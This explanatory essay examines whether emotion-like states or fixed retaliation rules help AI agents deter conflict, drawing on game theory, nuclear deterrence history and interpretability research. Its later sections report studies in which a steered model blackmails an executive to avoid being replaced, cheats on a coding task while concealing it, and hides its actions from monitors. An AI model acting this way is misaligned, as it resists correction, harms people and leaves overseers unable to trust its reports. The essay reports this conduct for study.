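A known end date can give agents a reason to attack in every round. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, and payoffs add up over the rounds. In round ten, attacking is better whatever the other agent does, because no rounds follow. If both agents expect war in round ten, peace in round nine brings 2 and then 1, for a total of 3. An agent that attacks a peaceful opponent in round nine also gets 3. If the opponent attacks in round nine, doing nothing brings 0 and attacking brings 1. Attacking in round nine is therefore never worse and sometimes better, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Many of the agents gave this argument as their reason for attacking.

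These results are good evidence that incentives alone can produce war. Nearly all the baseline wars began in round one, before any agent had done anything to resent. Revenge was impossible in any round because the first attack ended the game. Revealing the number of rounds was not an insult to any agent, but it raised Sonnet's war rate from zero to 100 percent.

The messages reduced war without changing the payoffs or binding anyone. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack a round in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise. But in 27 of the 34 wars that still occurred, only one agent attacked, so the other suffered the worst outcome. Agents without feelings may benefit from reassurance as people do, and may be just as easy to exploit.

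None of this proves the models had nothing like emotion. In the baseline game, GPT-5 justified attacking as a way to avoid the worst payoff. That is a recognized strategy for a cautious player, but a frightened player would do the same. With the payoffs above, ten rounds of peace are worth 20. If doing nothing in round one would secure all ten, an agent should attack only if it thinks the other is more than about 94 percent likely to attack immediately. If it cares only about the current round, it should always attack. Chupilkin gave the agents only a ranking of the payoffs and did not tell them whether payoffs added up across rounds, so either choice was consistent with the incentives.

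GPT-5 went to war in 19 of its 20 baseline games and Sonnet in none, although they faced the same payoffs, so the difference must come from the models themselves. The cause could be a habit of reasoning from game theory textbooks, a learned preference for cooperation, or an internal state that works like fear or trust. The agents' written reasons cannot show which, because, as Chupilkin warns, they are text produced under instructions and do not directly reveal how the models think. Researchers would also have to examine the models' internal activity.

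### How easily instructions change the result

If a model's aggression came from a fixed trait, such as having no fear, a small change in instructions should make little difference. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested the effect of simple changes. They adapted an earlier wargame in which copies of one model play eight nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation.

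The study used a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. With the default settings, the average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 1 to 0.01 cut the score by 48 percent, to 3.33. Asking the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 percent, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. A more general request to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by 28 percent. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent.

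The effect of temperature suggests that some of the escalation came more from random choice than from a consistent tendency to escalate. A nuclear action adds 60 to the score and a peaceful one subtracts at most 2, so a few random choices can raise the average a lot. The effect of the de-escalation prompt suggests that the model could find peaceful options but did not reliably look for them unless asked, whereas a frightened person might look for them unprompted.

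Elbaum and Panter describe freedom from emotion as an advantage for analysis but a possible weakness in a crisis, when leaders need to see the opponent's point of view, understand non-material losses, and slow down. Their results come from one small model, and the game did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A nation could have earned a low score by finding a good settlement or by letting others take advantage of it. The experiment therefore shows that users can make a model less aggressive, but it does not show whether doing so weakens deterrence.

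*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the setting matters. It tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, including 76 crisis scenarios. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are somewhat newer than the versions Payne used. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

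GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games but almost never chose nuclear use when Jensen and colleagues asked it for a single decision. The comparison is rough, because a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon and an opponent who may use one first. But both studies tested the same model, so a lack of fear cannot explain the difference.

The assigned role also affected the models' choices, as it may have in Payne's games. Jensen and colleagues found that the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. This need not be a bias, since the two countries have different strategies and weaknesses. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases.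 Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently even in the same games.

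## Commitment without emotion: fixed policies and automatic retaliation

Anger protects a defender by making retaliation likely. A defender can also do this by giving up the freedom to back down, as Schelling proposed, and a machine can give it up more completely than a person can. An AI agent could follow a fixed policy of retaliating against every attack without feeling anything. But if it reconsiders after an attack, it will find no material reason to retaliate.

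### Whether to carry out a threat that has failed

Philosophers argued over this problem during the later Cold War, because nuclear deterrence seemed to depend on the answer. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, since its enemy would probably detect a bluff. Suppose that without this intention there is a 50 percent chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people. With it, the chance falls to 1 percent, but retaliation would kill another 10 million. Forming the intention cuts expected deaths from 5 million to 200,000. Yet if the attack comes anyway, retaliating will kill 10 million people, most of them innocent, and save nobody.

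Kavka drew three conclusions, which he called paradoxes. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. A rational and good person cannot form such an intention, because they know they would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. It may therefore be right for a good person to try to become a worse person who cares more about retribution than about innocent lives.

Anger is only one of several ways to make a threat of retaliation believable. A vengeful person can easily form the intention to retaliate. For a defender whose threat nobody believes, Kavka noted that strategists had already thought of two substitutes, someone else who badly wants to punish the attacker and a machine programmed to retaliate automatically. He added a third, the defender's own corrupted future self.

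David Gauthier tried to remove the paradox in 1984 by arguing that retaliation could be rational. As MacIntosh (1991) reconstructs the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized*, if it was rational to adopt a policy of retaliating because the policy would probably prevent an attack, then it is also rational to carry the policy out, even at a loss. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agreed that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

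The obvious objection to retaliating is that the harm no longer achieves anything, since retaliation comes only after deterrence has failed, as Kroon points out in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, replied to Gauthier that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. Mark Vorobej, whose argument MacIntosh reports, applied Gauthier's own standard again after the attack. Retaliation is the best policy to have before an attack, but restraint is the best one to have afterwards. An agent that always adopts the best policy will therefore switch to restraint once it has been attacked, and an attacker who foresees this has no reason to fear retaliation.

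In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew much of his earlier defense and proposed that an agent should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made one. Ordinary promises pass this test. In the harbor example, B is still 2 ahead after keeping its promise. Carrying out a single threat fails the test, because a defender who retaliates in the deterrence game loses 14, while one who never made a threat loses only 10.

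But Gauthier thought a general policy of making threats could be rational. Suppose a defender will meet ten attackers and would lose 10 in each attack. Without the policy, all ten would strike, for a total loss of 100. With it, nine hold back and one reckless attacker strikes. Retaliating loses the defender another 4, for a total of 14. If retaliating would lose it 1,000 instead, the policy fails because the total loss would exceed 100. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent could not sincerely make what he called an apocalyptic threat. His revised theory can justify a company that answers price cuts with its own, but not a country that answers its own destruction with a nuclear strike.

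Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argued that even the past benefits of a disposition are no reason to act on it now. He imagined two people on a desert island, each of whom can see what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats. The other has made himself someone who always ignores threats, which once saved his life. Just as a rescue party lands, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets the other's coconut. Parfit thought it would plainly be irrational to keep the coconut and die, whatever the disposition had achieved. Similarly, the defender who meets ten attackers has already saved 90 by the time it has to retaliate, and it keeps the 90 whether or not it retaliates and loses another 4.

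Parfit seems right about this, unless later attackers are watching. Retaliation then brings a future benefit, so even a calm defender may have reason to retaliate. But an attacker cares about whether the defender will retaliate, so a defender that is certain to do so still deters attacks, even if retaliating would be irrational.

MacIntosh's own solution was for the defender to change its preferences so that it wants to retaliate, which would make retaliating rational. In effect, he recommended acquiring a vengeful disposition. People cannot easily do this on purpose, but a developer might be able to train such a disposition into an AI agent. MacIntosh also considered treating a disposition as a mechanism like a dead man's switch, which can be sensible to install even if what it later does serves no purpose. Neither approach answers Kavka's moral question, because someone still has to decide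 whether to build something that may kill people for no purpose.

Lewis doubted that the paradox applied to the nuclear deterrence America actually practiced. He pointed out that a country can sometimes deter an attack without intending to retaliate, by bluffing, making retaliation automatic, making its enemies fear uncontrolled rage, or leaving them uncertain about what will happen.

### A machine with a person inside

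The Soviet Union came closest to making retaliation automatic with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the system was inactive until someone turned it on. It then used radiation, earthquake and air pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it tested whether it could still communicate with the country's leaders. If it could not, it treated them as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

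Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority but left the last decision to a person. The journalist David Hoffman, in West Hawaii Today (2012), describes a handful of duty officers who might have had to make that decision, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button. Such an officer could have refused to launch, as Denis Healey said he would have. But if the officer was trained to follow the procedure, there would probably still have been the small chance of retaliation that nuclear deterrence depends on.

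Hoffman says Perimeter went on duty in 1985, while Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, gives 1986. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that the system existed and was still on duty, but Ryabikhin notes that official sources have not revealed how it works. Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about the system for Wired, told KPBS (2009) that he understood it was not on hair-trigger alert.

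The Soviet government never told the United States about Perimeter. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped perfect the system, told Hoffman that the secrecy was utter stupidity, because a retaliatory system deters only an enemy who knows about it. Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, which quotes Thompson's article, gives two explanations for the secrecy. The Soviets feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and they also wanted it to restrain their own leaders. A leader who sees missiles on a radar screen may launch at once for fear of losing the chance, but one who knows that retaliation will follow anyway can wait to find out whether the warning is real.

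This second purpose did not require the Americans to know about the system. It also shows that automatic retaliation can reduce the danger of false radar alarms, whereas anger would probably increase it. But Dead Hand could also give a false alarm, and RAND lists this as one of three ways an accidental nuclear war could begin.

### Programs that read each other

An enemy could not inspect Perimeter, but two computer programs could, in theory, inspect each other completely before either acts. In a model that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the other's code and base its move on it.

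In a single round of Chupilkin's game, a player again gets 3 for attacking a peaceful opponent, 2 if neither attacks, 1 if both attack, and 0 for doing nothing while the other attacks. Two ordinary rational players both attack and get 1 each.

Now suppose both players submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, do nothing. Otherwise, attack." The programs match, so both do nothing and each player gets 2. If one player secretly submits a different program in the hope of getting 3, the other player's program detects the difference and attacks, and the cheat gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program alone, which is why Tennenholtz called the result a program equilibrium. It doesn't require trust, anger or later rounds in which to punish a cheat.

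He proved that programs can support any possible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. These outcomes include peace but also very unequal bargains, so players who can read each other's code are not guaranteed fair treatment.

This program is also fragile, because two peaceful programs will attack each other if their text differs by a single space. Later researchers replaced the text comparison with a search for a proof of how the other program will behave. In practice, it is harder to verify that the code an opponent shows is the code that will run. A government could publish a peaceful program and install a different one. Even the genuine code of a large language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet work out from them how the model would respond to an attack.

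### How people respond to an automated nuclear threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether putting a computer in charge of a nuclear threat makes people more likely to believe it and back down. In September 2023, they asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, but had not explicitly mentioned nuclear weapons.

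The participants then read a second version, in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored him. Half read that he would make the final decision, and half read that a computer would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin had given the order, so the study avoided the secrecy problem that Yarynich complained about.

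Explicit threats of either kind worked better than the vague warning. The share of people who thought a nuclear strike likely if NATO crossed Putin's line rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. On average, people put the chance of a strike 12.3 percentage points higher when the computer was in control than when Putin was, and more of them strongly opposed crossing the line (20 percent compared with 10.9 percent).

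The later studies gave weaker support. In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people, but left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might let someone override the automation. People still found the automated threat more credible than the human one. They were also more willing to back down, but this difference was no longer statistically significant.

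In the third study, in October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both kinds of threat in random order. They put the chance of a strike at about 39 percent either way, but were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. The second study had found the opposite pattern, a clear effect on belief but not on backing down. These results fit poorly with the theory that automation makes people back down *because* they find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a computer was in control, the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

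Explicit threats also produced a backlash. Compared with the vague warning, they made the public see Russia as more threatening, and made people more willing to increase military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Automation did not make this backlash significantly worse, but it raised by more than 13 percentage points the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would launch by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. The politicians showed no such effect.

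This fear of accidents weakens the case for automation as a deterrent, because deterrence depends on how much an attack adds to the danger. In the first study, automation raised the expected chance of a strike by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points if it did not. Crossing the line therefore added no more to the danger than it did when Putin was in control. People may have backed down because they expected this to end the crisis and get the system turned off, or because the system frightened them. These were also survey answers about an imaginary war. In that war Putin was using the threat to protect a conquest, and people might respond differently to a machine that defends its owner's territory.

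### Anger compared with a programmed rule

If an AI agent needs a commitment device, its developers could try to copy anger or write a rule such as "retaliate after every attack". Either can deter the same attacker, but they differ in ways that affect how often they start or prolong a fight.

Anger shows in people's faces, though they can fake it, whereas an opponent can't see a retaliation rule until its owner reveals it. The rule can then show far more precisely than an angry face how its owner will respond, but only if the opponent can check that the rule really determines the response.

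Anger depends on the size of the injury and whether the offender meant it, but it can also spread to people who had nothing to do with the offense, as American anger over September 11 spread to Iraq. A rule can set retaliation precisely. In the deterrence game, retaliation does 15 units of damage, although anything above 10 would deter an attacker who was sure of retaliation. A programmer could set the damage at 11, while an angry defender might do more. But a rule responds only to what its designers can measure, and Perimeter's sensors could detect an explosion but not whether anyone had intended it.

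People often calm down when an offender apologizes and seems to mean it. Under a fixed rule, an apology changes nothing unless someone has written an exception for it, and a careless exception would let an attacker take the 10, apologize and keep it. A better rule might cancel the retaliation if the attacker returns the 10 and hands over another 4. The attacker would then end up at −4, which is bad enough to deter the attack but better than the −5 it would get from retaliation. The defender would gain 4 instead of losing 14. But the defender would also have a reason to invent attacks and claim compensation, so both sides would need a way to establish what happened.

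Anger also cools with time, which helps feuds end but weakens threats against anyone who can hide until the victim has calmed down. A fixed rule for retaliation is as strong after ten years as on the first day, so it may outlast the quarrel, the government that wrote it and everyone who remembers the reason for it. Whoever writes the rule can give it an expiry date, but an enemy who knows the date can wait until it has passed.

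The greatest difference is how easily someone can remove the commitment. A furious leader cannot simply decide to stop wanting revenge, and changing the minds of millions of furious voters is even harder. A machine's owner can switch it off or rewrite it, and has good reason to do so after an attack, because retaliation would lose the owner 4. If the attacker thinks the chance of this is more than one-third, the rule does not deter. An enemy may also try to disable the machine before attacking, as the Soviets feared the Americans would do to Perimeter.

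Removing the switch would make the threat more believable, but nobody could then stop the machine after a false alarm. An AI agent's threats are likewise most credible when its developers cannot shut it down or retrain it, but developers want that ability as a basic safety measure in case the agent behaves badly.

### Racing to commit

Each side is also tempted to use a commitment device before the other does. In the one-shot example, the bargaining range runs from 50 to 70. If A first commits irrevocably to fighting unless it gets 69, B's best response is to accept. If B first commits to giving A no more than 51, A's best response is to accept. If both commit before learning what the other has done, they go to war. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race. Parfit's island is a small example, since one man had bound himself to carry out every threat and the other to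 ignore every threat.

The race to commit first could be worse between AI agents because they may be able to bind themselves within seconds, before they have learned much about each other. Calmness would not prevent this. An agent might even avoid finding out what its opponent has done, because learning that the opponent had already committed would give it a reason to give in.

But joining the race isn't always sensible. Suppose A and B settle on 60 for A if neither commits. By committing to 69, A gains 9 if B is still flexible, and loses 1 if B has already committed, because A then gets 50 from war instead of 51 from giving in. A should therefore commit unless it thinks the chance that B has already committed is above 90 percent. Now suppose war would lose each side 1,000. A could demand 99 from a flexible B and gain 39, but if B has committed to giving A only 1, A ends up at −940 instead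 of 1. A should then commit only if it thinks the chance that B has already committed is below about 4 percent.

The risk of a ruinous war thus gives agents a strong reason not to commit blindly, which is the main argument against expecting such races to end in catastrophe. The argument assumes that agents correctly estimate both the chance of war and how bad it would be. The risk also deters them little in small conflicts, where fighting is only slightly worse than a bad bargain.

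### Giving threats a harmless target

Another proposal is meant to make threats between AI agents less destructive, rather than to prevent them. Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent large-scale suffering, suggested giving an agent a surrogate goal, which means making it care about something of no real value so that others will threaten that instead of something that matters.

Suppose A demands 10 from B and threatens to destroy a dam worth 30 to B. B's agent pays in 80 percent of such cases. When it refuses, A destroys the dam, so B loses an average of 6 per threat from the destruction, as well as what it pays. Now B's government trains its agent to treat an empty warehouse as if it were worth 30 too. A can expect the same payment by threatening the warehouse, and may prefer to do so because the warehouse is easier to reach. If A threatens the warehouse instead and the agent refuses,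 A burns down a building that nobody needs. B then pays as often as before but no longer loses dams.

For this to work, the agent has to give in to threats against the warehouse about as often as it would to threats against the dam. If it gives in less often, A will go back to threatening the dam. If it gives in more often, it will attract more threats.

The main objection is that a surrogate goal needs its own commitment device. Once A has threatened the warehouse, B's government would want to rewrite its agent to treat the building as worthless and refuse to pay. If A expects this, A will threaten the dam from the start. B can protect the dam only by convincing A that it will let its agent keep paying to save an empty warehouse.

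## Emotion-like states that language models learn in training

A large language model, an AI system trained to predict text and then trained further to act as an assistant or agent, could learn something like anger or fear without anyone intending it, whereas a rule of automatic retaliation has to be written on purpose. The model may represent anger, meaning that its internal activity differs between angry and calm situations. If it also acts on that representation as an angry person would, researchers call this a functional emotion. No experiment has settled whether the model feels anything.

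### Two ways to learn anger

Language models can learn emotion-like states by predicting human text. They are first trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of writing, and people's feelings affect what they write and do. A frustrated customer words an email differently from a satisfied one, so a model that keeps track of frustration will predict the email better. In post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model behaves, developers teach it to play a helpful assistant, but they can't specify how the assistant should react to everything. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) suggests that the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people.

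The other way is through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it reward. As in the indirect evolutionary approach, a disposition to retaliate should therefore spread if it increases reward, which it can do when the same agents meet repeatedly. Suppose that in each round two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose also that if A cheats once, B cheats back in the next round and then forgives. A gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so cheating gains A 2 now and loses it 3 in the next round. A will cooperate if the next round matters to it more than two-thirds as much as the present one. If B never forgives, A loses 2 in every later round, and B can deter A as long as each round matters to A more than half as much as the one before. *When Is a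 Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) derives both thresholds and points out that B needs at least one bit of memory to retaliate.

In practice, ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce greed instead. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families in a repeated game of this kind and in two games about dividing goods. All became greedy, including some that had started out fairly cooperative. Each model treats the other as a fixed part of its environment, so it learns that cheating raises its immediate reward but not that its cheating teaches the other to cheat. Smaller networks had behaved the same way for years. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how researchers gave such agents a model of how their opponents learn, and were surprised when the agents rediscovered tit-for-tat, the strategy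 of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move.

Piche and colleagues got a similar result from language models with a training method called Advantage Alignment. When the model's recent rounds have gone well, the method favors actions that help the opponent, and when they have gone badly, it favors actions that hurt the opponent. The trained model cooperated with cooperators, punished greedy proposals, and went back to cooperating when the opponent did. When the researchers trained a new model to exploit it, the new model learned to cooperate, which is the same effect a vengeful disposition would have if it deterred exploitation.

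However, two of the eight training runs still ended in greed, and nobody looked for anything like anger inside the models. The training method itself links recent harm to hurting the opponent, and the model may have learned only a habit of answering greed with greed. So there is evidence that reward can produce retaliation, given the right method, but the evidence on emotion-like internal states suggests that they come from human text.

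### How Anthropic found the emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, including "afraid", "humiliated" and "vengeful". The model wrote twelve one-paragraph stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all, without using the emotion's name or a direct synonym. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on each story as a list of numbers. For each emotion, they averaged these lists, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in unemotional conversations. The result was an emotion vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to that emotion concept.

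The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol, raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the activation of the "terrified" vector, although only one digit changed. The "angry" vector became more active when a user wanted help getting young, low-income players of a mobile game to spend more, and stayed active while the model listed the harms. This resembles human anger, which involves judging that someone is deliberately doing wrong, although the victims here were other people and not the model.

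*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated this part of the study on a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had never been trained as an assistant. Gemma's emotion vectors were arranged much like Claude's. The main dimension, from unpleasant to pleasant, correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The intensity dimension was less stable, and Hollowell did not count it as replicated. Claude also wrote the stories for this study, so the vectors show how Gemma represents emotion as Claude depicts it. Still, this is the best evidence for the first route, because the model had only learned to predict text.

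Even simple representations of text can carry information about emotion, though. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduced much of this kind of evidence without using a language model's internal activity. It represented each word by a fixed list of numbers and averaged these lists over a story. The averages identified the right emotion from twelve options 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. So some of what an "angry" vector captures may be the vocabulary of angry stories. This criticism does not apply to the experiments in which researchers changed the vectors and watched what the model did.

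### Desperation, calm and blackmail

These experiments use steering, which means raising or lowering the strength of a vector while the model runs. If the model's behavior changes, the vector can influence it.

In one test, the model played Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that the company is about to replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being tested to ever blackmail anyone in this scenario. They steered the model at a strength equal to 5 percent of the usual size of its internal activity.

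| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward desperation | 72% |
| Away from calm | 66% |
| Toward calm | 0% |
| Away from desperation | 0% |

There is also some evidence that desperation contributes to blackmail when the model isn't being steered. The researchers wrote six versions of the scenario and ran each fifty times, and the "desperate" vector tended to be more active in the versions that led to more blackmail.

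Fear seems to have no single effect on the model, just as it had none on human leaders. Steering away from nervousness increased blackmail, and the model justified its threats confidently, with few moral doubts. Nervousness therefore seems to restrain the model, while desperation pushes it to act. This fits the earlier argument that fear leads to attack when waiting seems dangerous and to restraint when acting seems dangerous. Steering toward either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotion in general was not the cause.

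Outside Claude, the evidence from this scenario is much weaker. *Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, found blackmail in 86 percent of runs without steering, 89 percent with steering toward desperation, and 82 percent with steering toward calm. These differences are in the expected direction, but with only 100 runs per condition, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three points more than half the time. The baseline of 86 percent also leaves little room for an increase.

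### When anger destroys its own leverage

Small increases in Claude's "angry" vector led to more blackmail, but larger ones led to less. Blackmail peaked when the increase was about 2.5 percent of the usual activity. At 10 percent, the model told the whole company about the affair and wrote "Let him BURN." Sofroniew and colleagues think extreme anger disrupted its planning.

Suppose Kyle would lose 30 if the affair came out and 10 if he kept Alex. While the affair is secret, he is better off by 20 if he keeps Alex to prevent exposure. Once everyone knows, he has already lost the 30, and keeping Alex would lose him another 10. A blackmailer therefore has to be hostile enough to make the threat but patient enough to wait for an answer. A furious blackmailer exposes the affair at once, which removes Kyle's reason to keep Alex.

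This suggests that more anger doesn't always make an agent a stronger bargainer. Anger helped the human players described earlier by making their threats believable, but they still waited to see what the other side would do. As Hirshleifer argued, anger deters because it depends on the offense. If Alex will expose Kyle whatever Kyle does, Kyle has no reason to do what Alex wants.

Strong anger might still have deterred Kyle from planning to replace Alex if he had known from the start that doing so would lead to exposure. The vengeful defender in the deterrence game benefits in the same way, because the attacker expects retaliation before deciding whether to attack. The blackmail test can't show whether this would work, because Kyle made his plans without being able to see how angry Alex was. It measures how willing the model is to threaten or punish, not whether anyone would give in.

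### Why a local state makes a poor grudge

Revenge requires a lasting grievance, but the emotion vectors mostly do not stay active for long. They track whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. When a user is frantic and the assistant answers calmly, the "calm" vector is nearly inactive on the user's words and rises on the assistant's. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in a story, so high activation of the "angry" vector doesn't necessarily mean the anger is the assistant's.

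Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting state. They generated conversations in which a character felt one of fifteen emotions but hid it or talked about something else, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activity. The classifier was right 39 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the type of conversation, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training examples.

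An earlier insult can still affect the model, because the model can use anything in its current text. When a passage mentions an angry person again, the vector for that person's anger becomes active again. A model could therefore stay hostile throughout a long negotiation by repeatedly referring back to what the other side did. The researchers also can't rule out a lasting state that their methods miss.

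But the grievance usually disappears with the text. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model keeps nothing between calls, and that chat services create continuity by resending the earlier conversation or using a separate memory. Suppose A cheats B's agent on Monday and negotiates with it again on Tuesday. Unless B's system supplies a record of Monday, the agent has no reason to treat A differently from a stranger. If A knows this, it only needs to fear what the agent can do before Monday's conversation ends.

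Models that can see a record of past rounds in a game can behave as though they hold grudges. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. Longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 percent of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21 percent when it could see eighty.

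To test whether the record's content mattered or only its length, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, which is strong evidence that the "grudge" depended on the record. Whoever controls the record can therefore delete the grudge after an attack, just as an owner can switch off a retaliation rule.

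The behavior also does not look much like rising anger. In the models' written reasoning, words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as common with long records as with short ones, while words about trust and continued cooperation became rarer. A model may defect because it no longer expects cooperation, rather than to punish anyone. However, counting words is a crude way to detect emotion, and Liu and colleagues did not measure emotion vectors.

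A lasting disposition can also change how a model reacts to the same record. In ten of the 28 combinations, the models cooperated at least 95 percent of the time however much of the record they could see, even though some of them often mentioned past defections. Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in one of the games. When the model could see eighty rounds, its cooperation in that game rose from 50 percent to almost 100, and it also rose in the other three games. Training made this model more forgiving, and different training could presumably make a model less so. Such a disposition would last beyond a single conversation, but the model would still need a record to know whom to punish.

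*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) examines whether past events change an agent's present emotions, values and view of itself, or whether the agent merely looks them up. The difference matters less for deterrence than it might seem, because an agent that looks up an old attack and then retaliates can be as dangerous as one that has resented it for years.

### What post-training changed

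Sofroniew and colleagues studied the effect of post-training on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by giving the same prompts to the final model and to the version trained only to predict text. They measured the vectors just before each reply. The overall pattern was similar in both versions, which is further evidence that the model had learned these representations mostly from text.

In the final version of the model, vectors for quiet, unhappy or thoughtful states such as "brooding", "gloomy", "vulnerable" and "reflective" were more active than in the earlier version. Vectors for more outwardly expressed states, including "playful" and "enthusiastic" but also "spiteful" and "obstinate", were less active. For example, the earlier version responded that it had no strong fear of being shut down. The final version responded that it found something unsettling about becoming obsolete, and its "brooding" vector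 was much more active. The changes in activity were nearly the same for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90.

A less spiteful and less obstinate agent should be harder to provoke into a fight that benefits nobody. But spite and obstinacy also help make threats believable, so post-training may have made Claude more like the calm defender that attackers can safely strike. This is only a guess, because the prompts did not test threats or retaliation. Training also did not remove anger altogether, since the "angry" vector became active in transcripts from the reinforcement learning stage when the model refused harmful requests.

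Developers might want to go further and penalize any sign of anger. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that this could teach a model to hide such states while they continue to influence it. In another of their experiments, they steered the model toward desperation during a programming task with an unrealistic speed requirement. It cheated, but nothing it wrote sounded desperate. If a model hid anger in this way, an opponent would face an agent that is likely to retaliate but gives no warning, which is the worst combination for deterrence.

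### Emotions or situations

The cosmologist Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the vectors in Anthropic's study may track situations rather than emotions. In many stories, an "agent with narrowing options" takes extreme measures, and people describe such agents as desperate. A model could learn to connect the situation with the extreme measures, and the "desperate" vector would then pick up the situation because it usually occurs together with desperation.

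Peiris draws mainly on the system card, or safety report, for a later model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model's "desperate" vector rose as it failed at a task and fell once it found a way forward, even by cheating. In one case, its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose while it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks changes in the situation explain these patterns better than emotion does. But people also feel relieved when they find a shortcut and pleased with wrong answers they believe are right, so these observations do little to distinguish between the two explanations.

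Steering the model toward positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering it toward negative ones reduced them, which is harder to explain with a simple emotional account. Steering it toward a "perfectionist" personality also reduced them, though perfectionism is a trait and not an emotion. Perhaps all the steering that reduced destructive actions made the model treat the situation as calling for care. But fear makes people more cautious and happiness can make them careless, so emotion could have the same effects.

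The disagreement is partly about definitions. If an emotion is an appraisal plus a tendency to act, then a state that represents being deliberately wronged and pushes the model to punish the wrongdoer is already close to anger. But the two accounts predict different things about what a monitor would miss. Peiris proposes checking the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview deliberately hid what it had done. If those vectors stay flat while other internal signals of concealment are strong, the states behind some dangerous behavior lie outside the emotions. An agent could then retaliate without any rise in its "angry" vector, and calming the agent would not necessarily prevent the retaliation.

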